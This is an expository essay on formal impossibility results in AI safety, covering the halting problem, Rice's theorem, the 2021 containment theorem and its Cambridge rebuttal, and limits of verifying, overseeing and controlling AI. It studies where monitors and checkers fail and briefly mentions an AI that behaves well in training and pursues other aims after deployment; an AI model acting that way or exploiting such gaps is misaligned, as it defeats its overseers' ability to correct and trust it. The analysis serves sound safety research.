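# Persuading sceptics of formal impossibility results in AI safety

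## What an impossibility result is and what sceptics doubt

An impossibility result is a proof that no method of a stated kind can solve a stated problem under stated assumptions. Mathematics, physics and computer science all contain such results. In AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, some researchers apply them to advanced AI and conclude that nobody can fully check, supervise or control it. Advocates of the argument hold this view or the weaker one that formal limits seriously restrict safe advanced AI. Sceptics doubt either that anyone has proved the limit or that it matters for real AI systems.

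A sceptic may reject a sound proof because its conclusion is unwelcome or strange, and an advocate may draw an unsupported conclusion from a sound proof.

### The parts of an impossibility result

*Impossibility Proofs and Quantum Bit Commitment* (2008) states a result from Greek geometry that nobody can construct one third of an arbitrarily given angle in a finite number of steps with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. The problem is to trisect any given angle. The excluded methods are all finite sequences of moves with the two tools. The assumptions are that the straightedge has no marks and that each new line or circle must start from points already on the page.

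Pierre Wantzel proved the result in 1837 (Lützen, 2009, *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?*). His proof covers infinitely many constructions, including those nobody has tried, by turning geometry into algebra. Starting from a segment of length 1, each step produces only lengths that come from earlier ones by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. Any length reached this way solves a polynomial equation that does not factor and whose degree is a power of two. Trisecting an angle of 60° would give the length cos 20°, which solves 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0. This equation has degree three and no rational root, so it does not factor. Since three is not a power of two, no sequence of steps, however long, produces cos 20°. A general method would have to trisect every angle, including 60°, so no such method exists.

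Wantzel's theorem still leaves ways to trisect an angle, exactly or approximately. Anyone can trisect a right angle with the permitted tools. Archimedes trisected arbitrary angles using a ruler with two marks. Repeated bisection comes as close to a third as one likes, because 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Replies to the AI results likewise settle for special cases, use better tools or accept a small error.

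The excluded class also needs a definition, which people can overlook. *Algorithms and Geometric Constructions* (2018) notes that the first impossibility proofs appeared without an exact definition of a geometric construction, and that Wantzel left out the step from geometry to algebra. These omissions did little harm because geometers broadly agreed about what a ruler and compass can do. A missing definition does more harm in AI safety, where there is no comparable agreement about what counts as overseeing or controlling an AI.

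### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Many of the AI results descend from a question about ordinary computer programs: will a given program, run on a given input, ever stop? This is the halting problem. It is undecidable, which means that no single procedure answers every case correctly in finite time. The result goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, and the proof is short. Suppose a checker H always gave the right answer. Write a program G that runs H on G's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction: if H predicts that G stops, G loops forever, and if H predicts that G loops, G stops at once. H is wrong about G either way, so no such H exists. (A standard construction gives a program access to its own code, so the self-reference is legitimate.)

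The proof rules out a checker that works on every program, but many individual programs are easy to check. For example, a tool called T2 can automatically prove that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to behaviour in general. If a property depends only on what a program computes, then two programs with the same outputs on the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. If at least one program has such a property and at least one does not, then no algorithm decides, for every program, whether the program has it. In symbols, let φₓ be the function that program number x computes, and let P be a set of computable functions, where a function may be undefined on some inputs. If P is neither empty nor the set of all such functions, then {x : φₓ ∈ P} is undecidable.

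Both restrictions are necessary. A property of a program's text, rather than its behaviour, can be easy to decide. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. A property that every program has, or that none has, is "trivial" in the theorem's sense, and a checker that always prints the same answer decides it.

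*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) turns the halting problem into a safety problem. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each may run. The forbidden action is opening a safe. For any computation, one can write the program "finish this computation, then open the safe", which is safe exactly when the computation never finishes. A gatekeeper who judged all such programs correctly would have solved the halting problem. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes and opens the safe only if it finds one. That program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

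Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, make the corresponding argument about alignment, or whether an AI system pursues the objectives its makers intended. They assume a "judge" function that labels each output acceptable or unacceptable, and show that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether all its outputs would be acceptable. Their counterexample is a model that runs a copy of the proposed verifier on itself and produces an unacceptable output if the verdict is "aligned". The containment theorem of 2021, about deciding whether a program would harm people, also relies on the halting problem.

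### Four meanings of "impossible"

In ordinary speech "impossible" covers at least four claims, and arguments about AI safety slide between them.

| Claim | An AI safety sentence of this kind | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. | An error in the proof |
| Possible but infeasible | Trying every input would settle whether this network's outputs are acceptable, but no computer could finish. | A much cheaper method |
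| Not solved yet | Nobody has written a function that judges correctly whether any given output agrees with human values. | Somebody writing one |
| Not solvable to perfection | No method can make it certain that an AI will never cause harm, though some methods make harm less likely. | A guarantee with no exceptions |

Infeasibility is easy to mistake for impossibility because the practical result can be the same. Melo and colleagues point out that a standard neural network does a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed size. If the input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ cases to check, so the question is "decidable, though intractable". For 1,000 bits, the number of cases has more than 300 digits. A cleverer method might reduce the work for a particular network, so infeasibility is usually a weaker claim than undecidability. But infeasibility can sometimes be proved. Pérez-Acle proves that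 if a rule covers only a program's first T steps, a checker can always reach a verdict, but any checker that is never wrong must take essentially T steps on some program.

Gumbau Mezquita uses "unverifiability" to cover both undecidability and intractability, which he distinguishes in the body of the paper. A reader who remembers only the title will not know which one applies to the system they care about.

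An unsolved problem has no proof in either direction. Goldbach's conjecture might be proved or refuted next year, and the gatekeeper would then have a verdict on that one program. Mathematicians took a long time to distinguish clearly between unsolved problems and impossible ones. Lützen (2011), in *Mathematical Impossibility in History and in the Classroom*, argues that statements of impossibility began as a kind of remark about mathematics and only later became theorems within it. He adds that students and amateurs still find them notoriously hard to understand. "We have no idea how to align a superintelligence" may be true and alarming, but it is a remark of the older sort rather than a theorem.

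Rice's theorem is largely a claim about perfection, because it concerns a checker that must answer every case, always correctly, in finite time. Useful methods become possible when one of these demands is dropped. A checker may reject every program it cannot prove safe, though it will also reject some safe ones, or it may make occasional mistakes. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, conclude that the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of safety but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, and then ask how much is enough. The question is easy for a spam filter. If a single failure could kill everyone, an advocate will reply that even a small remaining probability of failure is too much, and the two sides are then disagreeing about tolerable risk rather than mathematics.

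### Verification, oversight and control

People also conflate verification, oversight and control of AI systems. Verification means proving, or showing with checkable evidence, that a system has a stated property. Oversight means that people or other systems monitor what the system does and judge whether it is acceptable. Control is the ability to keep the system's behaviour and effects within chosen bounds. A limit on one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

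In verification, a formal limit means that no procedure can certify every safe system and no unsafe ones. Rice's theorem directly implies limits of this type.

A limit on oversight would mean that some violations never show up in anything an overseer can observe, or that the overseer cannot judge what shows up. Pérez-Acle's results distinguish this from a limit on verification. Take the rule "never open the safe". Anyone who runs the program and watches will eventually see any violation, but no amount of uneventful watching can verify that the program will always comply. Outside a simulation, the watcher learns of the violation only after the safe is open. Other rules are harder to police. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. A leak may consist only in one report ending sooner than the other, and an observer cannot tell a report that has ended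 from one that is merely slow. Suppose instead that the program must eventually answer every request. At any moment, a request that will never be answered looks the same as one that is still waiting. For these two rules, no procedure can confirm all the violations, and none can confirm all the compliant programs.

Gumbau Mezquita claims that using one AGI to supervise another also has a limit. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) He argues that any supervisor adequate to audit an AGI must itself be an AGI, so the question of who verifies the supervisor recurs at every level. If the premise holds, adding more levels of supervisors never yields an unconditional certificate. The argument leaves open whether the supervisors would catch most of the dangerous behaviour.

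Brcic and Yampolskiy define control as one system's ability to influence another to bring about the states it desires. A formal limit on control would mean that no available influence keeps the other system within bounds. This is a stronger claim than a limit on verification, because people can sometimes control a system they cannot verify. Melo and colleagues describe a simple design in which a filter is placed after any model that is guaranteed to halt. The filter runs the judge function on each output and replaces rejected outputs with a harmless default. The combined system always satisfies the judge function, even though nobody has verified the model inside it. The design depends on a good judge function, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty in practice. This moves the obstacle from the table's "impossible in principle" row to its "not solved yet" row. The obstacle may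 be no easier to overcome, but the move changes what a proof can contribute.

### Three kinds of doubt

Someone who says "I don't believe the impossibility proof" may mean that the proof is invalid, that its assumptions do not fit real systems, or that its conclusion does not matter in practice, and each objection needs a different response.

An invalid proof contains a wrong step or a term that changes meaning partway through. Generations of mathematicians have checked the proofs behind the halting problem and Rice's theorem, so this doubt does not apply to them. Newer arguments that extend these results to AI may still contain such errors. Brcic and Yampolskiy, who are sympathetic to impossibility results, mark several as not fully rigorous, including three of their own for which they give proof sketches. Settling such doubts requires reading the argument line by line.

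Sceptics who doubt the assumptions often point out, correctly, that real computers have finite memory. A deterministic machine with finite memory must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so whether it halts is decidable in principle. But a machine with a million two-state parts has so many possible states that the number is about three hundred thousand digits long, which makes deciding infeasible in practice. Melo and colleagues similarly reply that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it.

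A better objection of this type concerns the word "arbitrary". Rice's theorem is about a checker that must work for every program, while engineers choose which programs to build. Melo and colleagues therefore start from a finite set of models and operations with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. This produces an infinite family of systems that are aligned by construction. They also prove the undecidability result themselves, and it remains true but does not apply to this family.

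Sceptics who accept both the proof and its assumptions may still doubt that bad cases are common. Rice's theorem is a worst-case result, so it establishes that bad cases exist but not how often they occur. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to defeat their checker, and found that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". Sceptics can fairly cite this, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because random programs do not much resemble the software that an AI would write. Melo and colleagues also discuss the possibility of an AI that behaves well in training and then pursues something else after deployment. Such an AI might be the kind of adversary for which the worst case is the relevant one. Answering this doubt would require evidence about how often hard cases arise and how much harm they do, rather than another proof of the theorem.

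None of these doubts requires thinking that AI is harmless. Many sceptics of impossibility work on AI safety because they expect advanced AI to be dangerous by default. Melo and colleagues, for example, call safe deployment increasingly critical and deny that their theorem makes guaranteed alignment impossible. They place their work beside that of Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who regard provably safe systems as the only viable path to controllable AGI. Someone with that view has good reason to fear AI built in the usual way and to resist the claim that verification is hopeless. An advocate who offers such a person more evidence of danger is arguing for something they already believe.

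### The scope gap

Much of the dispute is about the difference between what a theorem covers and the real system someone applies it to, which may be called the scope gap. The theorem's assumptions may not hold for the system, the methods people would actually use may fall outside the class it rules out, or the problem they need to solve may be easier than the one in the proof.

In his first corollary, Gumbau Mezquita concludes from Rice's theorem that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a Turing-complete AGI is undecidable, where "Turing-complete" means able to run any program given enough time and memory. But the theorem concerns the whole collection of programs, and only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. For one fixed system, the question "is it safe on every input?" has a single answer, and some trivial procedure prints that answer, even if nobody knows which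 procedure it is.

An advocate can point out that a result about all programs can also limit a single system. If the system will run any code that a user supplies, and that code can trigger a forbidden action, then each input is in effect a new program. No algorithm can then predict, for every input, whether the forbidden action will follow. This limits prediction across all inputs, but it does not rule out a filter that blocks the action itself.

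Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a verifier can, in principle, certify one fixed finite system at one moment. For him, the decisive limit is what the system becomes when it rewrites itself. He concludes that a certificate can be relied on to last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour, and he no longer counts such a system as general. In the construction of Melo and colleagues, a system that modified itself only by operations proven to preserve alignment could go on changing and keep its certificate. This looks like a counterexample, but Gumbau Mezquita's definition of generality, which requires open-ended self-modification, excludes such a system. Whether the AI that companies want to build needs this kind of generality is an engineering question, and neither paper shows how capable a system confined to proven operations could become.

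## The 2021 containment theorem and the rebuttal to it

In January 2021 the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which argued that "total containment is, in principle, impossible" for a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the best human minds. Press offices and journalists repeated the claim, mostly without the word "total". In February a Cambridge research centre that takes the dangers of AI seriously published a rebuttal. The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about the scope gap.

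### The two-line program

The paper follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted proposals for controlling a superintelligence into two groups. Some limit what the machine can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet or fitting triggers that shut it down. Others shape its goals, for example by programming ethical rules into it. Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that somebody has already written a perfectly reliable set of control rules in a precise programming language, and they ask whether an algorithm could apply them.

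The 2021 paper divides containment between two functions. Harm(R, D) takes the machine's program R and its input D, which may be as complex as the state of the world, and returns "true" if running R on D will harm humans and "false" otherwise. Control(R, D), which is easy to write once Harm exists, calls Harm and blocks the run if the answer is "true" or allows it if "false".

To show that Harm cannot exist, they construct a program named HaltHarm. Its input is any program T together with an input I for T, and it has two lines:

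1. Run T on I.
2. Call HarmHumans().

HarmHumans() is an operation that harms people and finishes in finite time. The first line cannot harm anyone, because T runs in isolation from the outside world. The second line runs only if the first halts. So HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I.

Suppose somebody had a Harm function that was always right. To find out whether T halts on I, they would give Harm the program HaltHarm and the pair (T, I), without running HaltHarm. The answer "true" would mean that T halts, and "false" would mean that it runs forever. This would work for every T and I, so it would solve the halting problem. Therefore no such Harm function exists.

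The question can be hard even when T is simple. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with busy beavers. Of all the n-state Turing machines that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, a busy beaver leaves the most marks on the tape. The best five-state machine known in 2021 ran for 47,176,870 steps before stopping, and about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. If T had been one of those machines, a perfect Harm function would have had to answer a question that specialists had been unable to answer. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining five-state machines and confirmed that the best known machine was a busy beaver. This is compatible with the theorem because, as Alfonseca and colleagues point out, the problem may be decidable for any given n, but the complexity of the algorithm that decides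 it has to grow without limit as n increases.

### From an undecidable question to an uncontainable machine

So far, the theorem covers all programs, most of which are not remotely intelligent. To connect it with superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine's program can simulate a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program), that its possible inputs include every input a universal machine can take, and that its language contains the operation HarmHumans(). They conclude that "the containment problem is incomputable". Getting from that conclusion to the claim in the paper's title takes at least five premises.

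- Containment means sorting every case correctly. By the paper's definition, a machine is containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A sealed box that never lets the machine act would prevent the harm but fail the definition.
- Control works by prediction. The Control function gives its verdict before the run, so the proof does not cover a guard that watches the run and blocks the harmful operation when the program reaches it.
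- The machine can run arbitrary programs as subroutines.
- The machine actually does run them, and makes a harmful action depend on how they turn out.
- No superintelligence worth having belongs to a smaller class of programs that people can check.

Alfonseca and colleagues state the premise about arbitrary programs and argue for the one about smaller classes. Their definitions include the first two premises. They do not state the fourth, but applying the theorem to a particular machine requires it.

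For example, suppose a program simulates any machine it receives as input, prints "finished" if the simulation ends, and never calls HarmHumans(). It satisfies the assumption because it can simulate a universal machine, its inputs include every program, and its language contains the harmful operation. But it is harmless on every input, as anyone can see by reading it. The theorem is still true, since no checker works for all programs, but this universal machine is easy to contain. An advocate would have to show that a real superintelligence is more like HaltHarm than like this program.

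The formal definition of a superintelligent machine also leaves out intelligence. A machine qualifies if it takes input from the world, acts on the world according to its program's output, and can simulate any Turing machine. An ordinary laptop with a network connection does all of this, if one ignores its finite memory. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly note that nobody can prove that launching a smartphone app will not eventually lead to nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day, confident that it won't. They claim, more modestly, that this "practical safety" may not carry over to a superintelligence, especially one that keeps learning. That is plausible, but it depends on how such a system would behave, which they acknowledge computability theory cannot settle.

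The 2021 paper argues briefly against relying on smaller classes of programs. It says that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. It also says that a superintelligence would need a Turing-complete language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. The argument about language is weak, because engineers can write a checkable program in a language that also allows uncheckable ones. The argument about input is stronger, because proving that a system will not harm people requires a formal description of both the harm and the part of the world where it might happen. Nobody has such a description for a system that advises governments on epidemics.

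### How the claim grew and shrank

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues put an earlier version of the paper online in 2016, titled *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. It had the same theorem and assumption, but its abstract called "such containment" impossible, while the published abstract has "total containment". The published version also adds a paragraph about approximate solutions, in which they concede that people would at best have to live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful.

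This is a large concession, since most engineering accepts a small error rate. But an error rate is an average over some collection of programs, so a checker that errs on one program in a billion offers little reassurance if the AI has been looking for that program. Not every change to the abstract made it more cautious. The required simulation was described as theoretically and practically "infeasible" in 2016, and as "impossible" in 2021.

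The authors' own institutions then dropped the qualification, so journalists did not have to invent the exaggeration. The Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, said the team had shown it would be "fundamentally impossible" to control a superintelligent AI. *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, from IMDEA Networks, the Madrid institute of another co-author, also said that control would not be possible.

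Their headlines varied. The Next Web's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021), dated 12 January, at least mentioned algorithms, the subject of the proof. Two days later, Synced published *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021), with a headline that continued "New Study Says 'No'". *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large engineering association, headlined Charles Q. Choi's article "Superintelligent AI May Be Impossible to Control; That's the Good News". According to the opening lines, as reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation on 21 January 2021, the bad news was that the research also ended any hope of detecting such an AI just before its creation.

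Manuel Alfonseca, the lead author, was more careful than any of these headlines. He told Synced that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all", and that the theorem will remain a theoretical exercise if nobody ever builds even a human-level AI. The quoted claim still goes a little beyond the proof, which shows that no single algorithm gives the right verdict in every case, not that there is a particular AI nobody could control.

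Iyad Rahwan, another author, gave an explanation in the Max Planck release that is harder to follow. He said that an algorithm that commands an AI not to destroy the world might halt its own operations, and that nobody would then know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain it. He seems to have meant a checker that simulates the AI and waits for the simulation to end. If it never ends, an observer cannot tell whether the checker just needs more time. Checkers that simulate do have this problem, but the proof covers every possible checker. A reader who knew only the press release could reasonably think that a cleverer checker would avoid the problem.

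### The reply from Cambridge

On 25 February 2021 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to human survival, published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. Its writers worried that, if the popular summaries were right, funders would have to take money away from formal verification and AI safety, because both fields would be trying to do something impossible.

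The reply accepts the reduction and traces its core to Rice's theorem, but objects that a similar argument would seem to make every program unpredictable. This is plainly false, since a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, while engineers want to know about the particular program in front of them. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but mathematicians have still proved Pythagoras' theorem.

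The CSER writers also answer the premise about arbitrary subroutines, replying that engineers could in principle build an AI that does not execute them. They doubt that a system that systematically ran arbitrary subroutines would deserve to be called superintelligent. A sensible system would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help with the task. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. But being able to run any program is different from actually running it. CSER replies that people can simulate any program, yet what they do follows some logic, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle.

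The reply ends by conceding that complex AI programs may still be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences, which CSER calls "a great potential source of risk". The writers object that this risk does not follow from computability theory and that the paper did not explain its conclusions clearly.

The reply succeeds as an answer to the paper's title and to the press. It is less fair to the body of the paper, since it attributes to Alfonseca and colleagues the conclusion that AI safety is impossible for superintelligent systems and leaves out their paragraph about small error rates. It also claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes "deliberate effort", but the busy beaver research suggests otherwise. The 40 or so five-state machines that proved hard to analyse turned up in a search through millions of small machines, and nobody designed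 them to be difficult. This supports the view that such programs are rare, but not that somebody has to make them on purpose.

The Pythagoras analogy has a limit too. It shows that a general impossibility leaves room for particular proofs, which is all CSER needs to rebut the title. But everyone already knows that Pythagoras' theorem is provable. "This AI will never seriously harm anyone" might also prove to be provable, or it might stay unresolved for centuries, as some conjectures do, or never become precise enough to prove. An advocate who has lost the argument about impossibility can still ask a sceptic what reason there is to expect a proof.

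### Whether learned systems are checkable

CSER's advice to write transparent code fits conventional software better than modern AI. Developers choose a neural network's structure and training procedure. Training then sets the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the network does, and no programmer chooses those numbers with a proof in mind. Manuel Cebrian, who co-wrote the containment paper, made this point in the Max Planck Society release, saying that some machines already perform important tasks without their programmers fully understanding how they learned them.

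Melo and colleagues say much the same about current methods for controlling language models' behaviour. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, have models criticise their own answers against written principles, or add filters to catch harmful output. These methods all depend on learning, and none has a provable guarantee. Melo and colleagues propose assembling systems from proven parts before training, but in 2025, four years after CSER wrote that an AI could in principle be engineered to be checkable, they described applying this approach to language models as future work.

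None of this makes the containment theorem a sound argument about neural networks. A trained network is one particular program, and the halting problem does not arise for a single pass through a standard network. There are also better ways to check a network than trying every input. Melo and colleagues point to work by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun that divides a network's possible inputs into regions. Within each region the network behaves like a simple linear function, so a checker can go region by region. The obstacles are that a large network has many regions and that harm has no formal definition. For an advocate arguing that nobody can verify today's systems, these obstacles are better evidence than the halting problem, though they do not prove that verification is impossible.

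### Whether a general agent can avoid arbitrary code

Developments since 2021 have supported the premise about arbitrary subroutines more than the reply to it. In 2021 it was natural to imagine a powerful AI that answered questions or made plans without needing to run arbitrary programs. Many AI agents (systems that act over many steps with little supervision) now routinely write and run code. Melo and colleagues cite a classification by Margaret Mitchell and others in which the most autonomous agents create and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. Mitchell and her co-authors argue that nobody should develop such agents. If developers followed that advice, the premise would be false, but this would not show that agents can be as useful without running such code.

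However, running arbitrary code is not harmful in itself. The first line of HaltHarm can run any program, and the proof requires that line to be safe. The harm comes from the second line, HarmHumans(), where the system acts on the world. An easy defence within the paper's model is to let the machine run any computation but disable HarmHumans(). A guard that did this would never have to predict whether the first line finishes.

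Real systems have no single instruction labelled as harmful. An agent sends messages, moves money, edits files and starts programs, any of which may be harmless or disastrous depending on the circumstances. A guard therefore has to recognise a harmful action when the agent attempts it, and may have to recognise a series of innocent-looking actions that do harm together. This difficulty may well be worse than the halting problem in practice. But Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem is not evidence for it, because they assume that harm is a labelled instruction.

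Later authors still rely on the disputed premise. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses results by Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. It calls this expressiveness "assumed presumably necessary" for artificial general intelligence. A reader persuaded by CSER would accept the mathematics but not that assumption.

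### Programs that always halt

If the trouble comes from programs that may run forever, one response is to build AI only from programs that always halt. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives a reason to think this would exclude little of value. Fox mainly disputes a side claim in the containment paper, that Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether a machine is superintelligent, so people might not know when one had arrived. Fox replies that Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, whereas intelligence also depends on how fast it computes. If ChatGPT had needed a year to answer each question, people would have been less inclined to call it intelligent, even if the answers were the same.

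For any program, a programmer can write a slower one with the same outputs by adding useless loops. So if intelligence requires answering within some time limit, two programs with identical outputs can differ in intelligence, and Rice's theorem does not apply. Fox offers the time limit as a conjecture and concludes that intelligence has not been proven either decidable or undecidable. The objection does not affect the theorem about harm, because HaltHarm does not depend on Rice's theorem.

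But the conjecture restricts what the harm theorem covers. Suppose every intelligent machine finishes within a time limit that people can calculate. HaltHarm exceeds that limit whenever T runs forever, so it doesn't count as an intelligent machine, and the proof cannot use it. Under the same assumption, a tester can run a machine on a given input in a sealed simulation, wait until the limit has passed and inspect the output, but the tester still needs some way to recognise a harmful output.

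Melo and colleagues propose building every AI system so that it reaches a final state within a bounded number of steps, and they show how easily a system can lose this property. A language model produces text until it generates an end marker. Nothing guarantees that it will generate one, so the surrounding software stops the model after a fixed number of steps. An agent puts the model inside a second loop, which feeds the results of each action back in and calls the model again. The agent may therefore run forever even though each call halts, unless the outer loop also has a fixed limit.

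Melo and colleagues also suggest a softer mechanism, a utility function of the form U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. They say this mathematically guarantees halting. But the guarantee holds only if the system actually maximises U, and whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers gave it is the question they set out to answer. The counter is safer because it works whatever objective the system pursues.

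Melo and colleagues also claim that once halting is certain, a system's other properties, including its alignment, become decidable. This holds if inputs have a fixed maximum size, as in their neural network example, or if a checker examines one run at a time. It can fail if a checker must cover inputs of any size. For example, a program could take a number n, run T for n steps and then stop, misbehaving exactly when T has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but it misbehaves on some input if and only if T eventually halts, so no algorithm can decide, for every program of this kind, whether it is safe on all inputs.

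With both limits in place, the question is decidable, and the remaining problem is the amount of computation required. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the search to about 2⁸⁰ possibilities, but inputs of only ten characters of plain text already reach that number. A guarantee for any useful assistant would therefore have to come from how the system is built.

The step limit takes away very little of a system's usefulness. Alfonseca and colleagues rejected restricted classes of programs because the world's hardest problems seemed to demand full generality, but fighting an epidemic doesn't require a computation without a deadline. A system that must stop after a very large number of steps can do everything an unrestricted one would do in that time. For the same reason, the limit does little to prevent harm. A system can do damage long before its deadline, or start another program on a different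 computer, where the original step counter has no effect.

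## How authors of later theorems address doubting readers

Anyone who published an AI impossibility result after 2021 could expect three objections: that engineers learn little about the program they are building from a theorem about all programs, that real machines are finite, and that bad cases may be rare. Some authors respond by narrowing their conclusions and stating what they are not claiming, while others respond with more theorems and stronger language. Their papers are evidence of what they tried, but not of whether any sceptical reader changed their mind.

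### What the survey counts as proved

The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, which the peer-reviewed journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published in 2023, sorts impossibility results by the mechanism behind them. Its authors see one pattern in nearly all of them, a mismatch in size between what a method has to work with and what it has to cover, and they divide it into five types:

- Deduction: a finite set of rules cannot settle every question of some kind. The halting problem and Rice's theorem belong here.
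- Induction: a finite amount of experience fits many different models. The "no free lunch" theorems, for example, show that all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible problems.
- Indistinguishability: different causes produce the same data, so collecting more data doesn't help. For example, behaviour alone cannot reveal which part of it comes from an agent's preferences and which from its way of planning.
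- Trade-offs: several desirable properties cannot all hold at once, as in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems.
- Intractability: an answer exists, but finding it takes too much time or memory.

This classification is useful to a sceptic because the types have different remedies. A no-free-lunch theorem no longer applies once the learner is allowed to assume something about the problem, and extra assumptions can also separate preferences from planning. The limits on deduction are harder to avoid, and Brcic and Yampolskiy call them the most damning for AI safety.

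The preprint's main table has a column for whether anyone has proved each result. Of its 46 rows, 33 have a plain "yes", five have a "yes" with a mark for lack of rigour, and eight have a "no". (One of the 33 is a possibility result, about settings where some algorithms do beat others.) The classical theorems of logic and computer science are all in the "yes" group. The claims closest to what advocates want are more mixed. The containment theorem and the unverifiability of software get a plain "yes", while the unpredictability and uncontrollability of advanced AI get the mark for lack of rigour. The claims that people cannot always interrupt an AI or get an accurate and comprehensible explanation from it get a "no".

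Yampolskiy, who wrote the original argument for uncontrollability, also co-wrote the survey that criticises it. The survey notes that the proof works in degenerate conditions, covers only an AI that takes its orders literally, and would apply just as well to controlling a human being, or oneself. Sceptics can use these comments against the claim, but the comments also give them some reason to trust the rows marked "yes", since the authors were willing to criticise an argument that one of them wrote.

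### Evidence that a machine can check

Pérez-Acle credits the containment paper for its reduction and asks what else follows from it. His gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for programs it may run and one for programs it must refuse. Each entry needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For a program that opens the safe, the certificate is a number of steps, and the gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that long. Many safe programs have certificates too. For example, if the code contains no instruction that opens the safe, the code itself is the certificate.

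The asymmetry theorem establishes that certificates can cover exactly the unsafe programs, but not exactly the safe ones. If they could cover exactly the safe ones, anyone could solve the halting problem. To find out whether a computation stops, they would take the program "finish this computation, then open the safe", which is safe only if the computation never stops. They would then alternate between running the computation and testing possible safety certificates for the program until either the computation stopped or a certificate turned up.

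Neither rulebook can be complete for the rule that every request must eventually get an answer. Pérez-Acle proves this with two programs built around an arbitrary computation. When the first program receives request number n, it runs the computation for n steps and answers unless the computation has finished. If the computation never ends, every request gets an answer. If it ends at step 500, every request from number 500 onwards goes unanswered. A certificate of compliance would therefore again certify that the computation never ends. The second program answers each request only after the computation finishes, so it breaks the rule exactly when the computation never ends, and a certificate of violation would certify that too. A similar pair of programs works for the rule against leaking a secret.

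A more general theorem in the paper explains these differences. For a rule that judges only visible behaviour, certificates can cover one side exactly when a finite record of events always shows that a program belongs there, nothing the program does later can change that, and a machine can list all such records. "Opened the safe" meets these conditions, while "never opens the safe" and "answers every request" do not. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who write rules to require, where possible, something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. The advice is sound, but a rule that is easier to check may be a worse rule, since a program can publish its signed statement and then do harm.

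The paper also constructs a safe program that a given rulebook does not certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the safe would open and the certificate would be wrong. A rulebook that is never wrong therefore does not certify it, so the search never succeeds, the safe stays shut, and the program is safe. The program is short, only a fixed amount longer than the rulebook's checking code. Anyone who trusts the rulebook can see that the program is safe and extend the rulebook to certify it, but the extended rulebook then fails to certify another safe program built in the same way.

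### The Goldbach program

Most readers will find that self-referential program contrived. The program that opens the safe only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is a less contrived example, because it is short and readable, and nobody wrote it to trick a gatekeeper. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding a counterexample. Pérez-Acle ran a version of the program for up to a million steps, and it passed every test. As a control, he encoded the false claim that every square is below one million, and that program failed the test at step 1,001.

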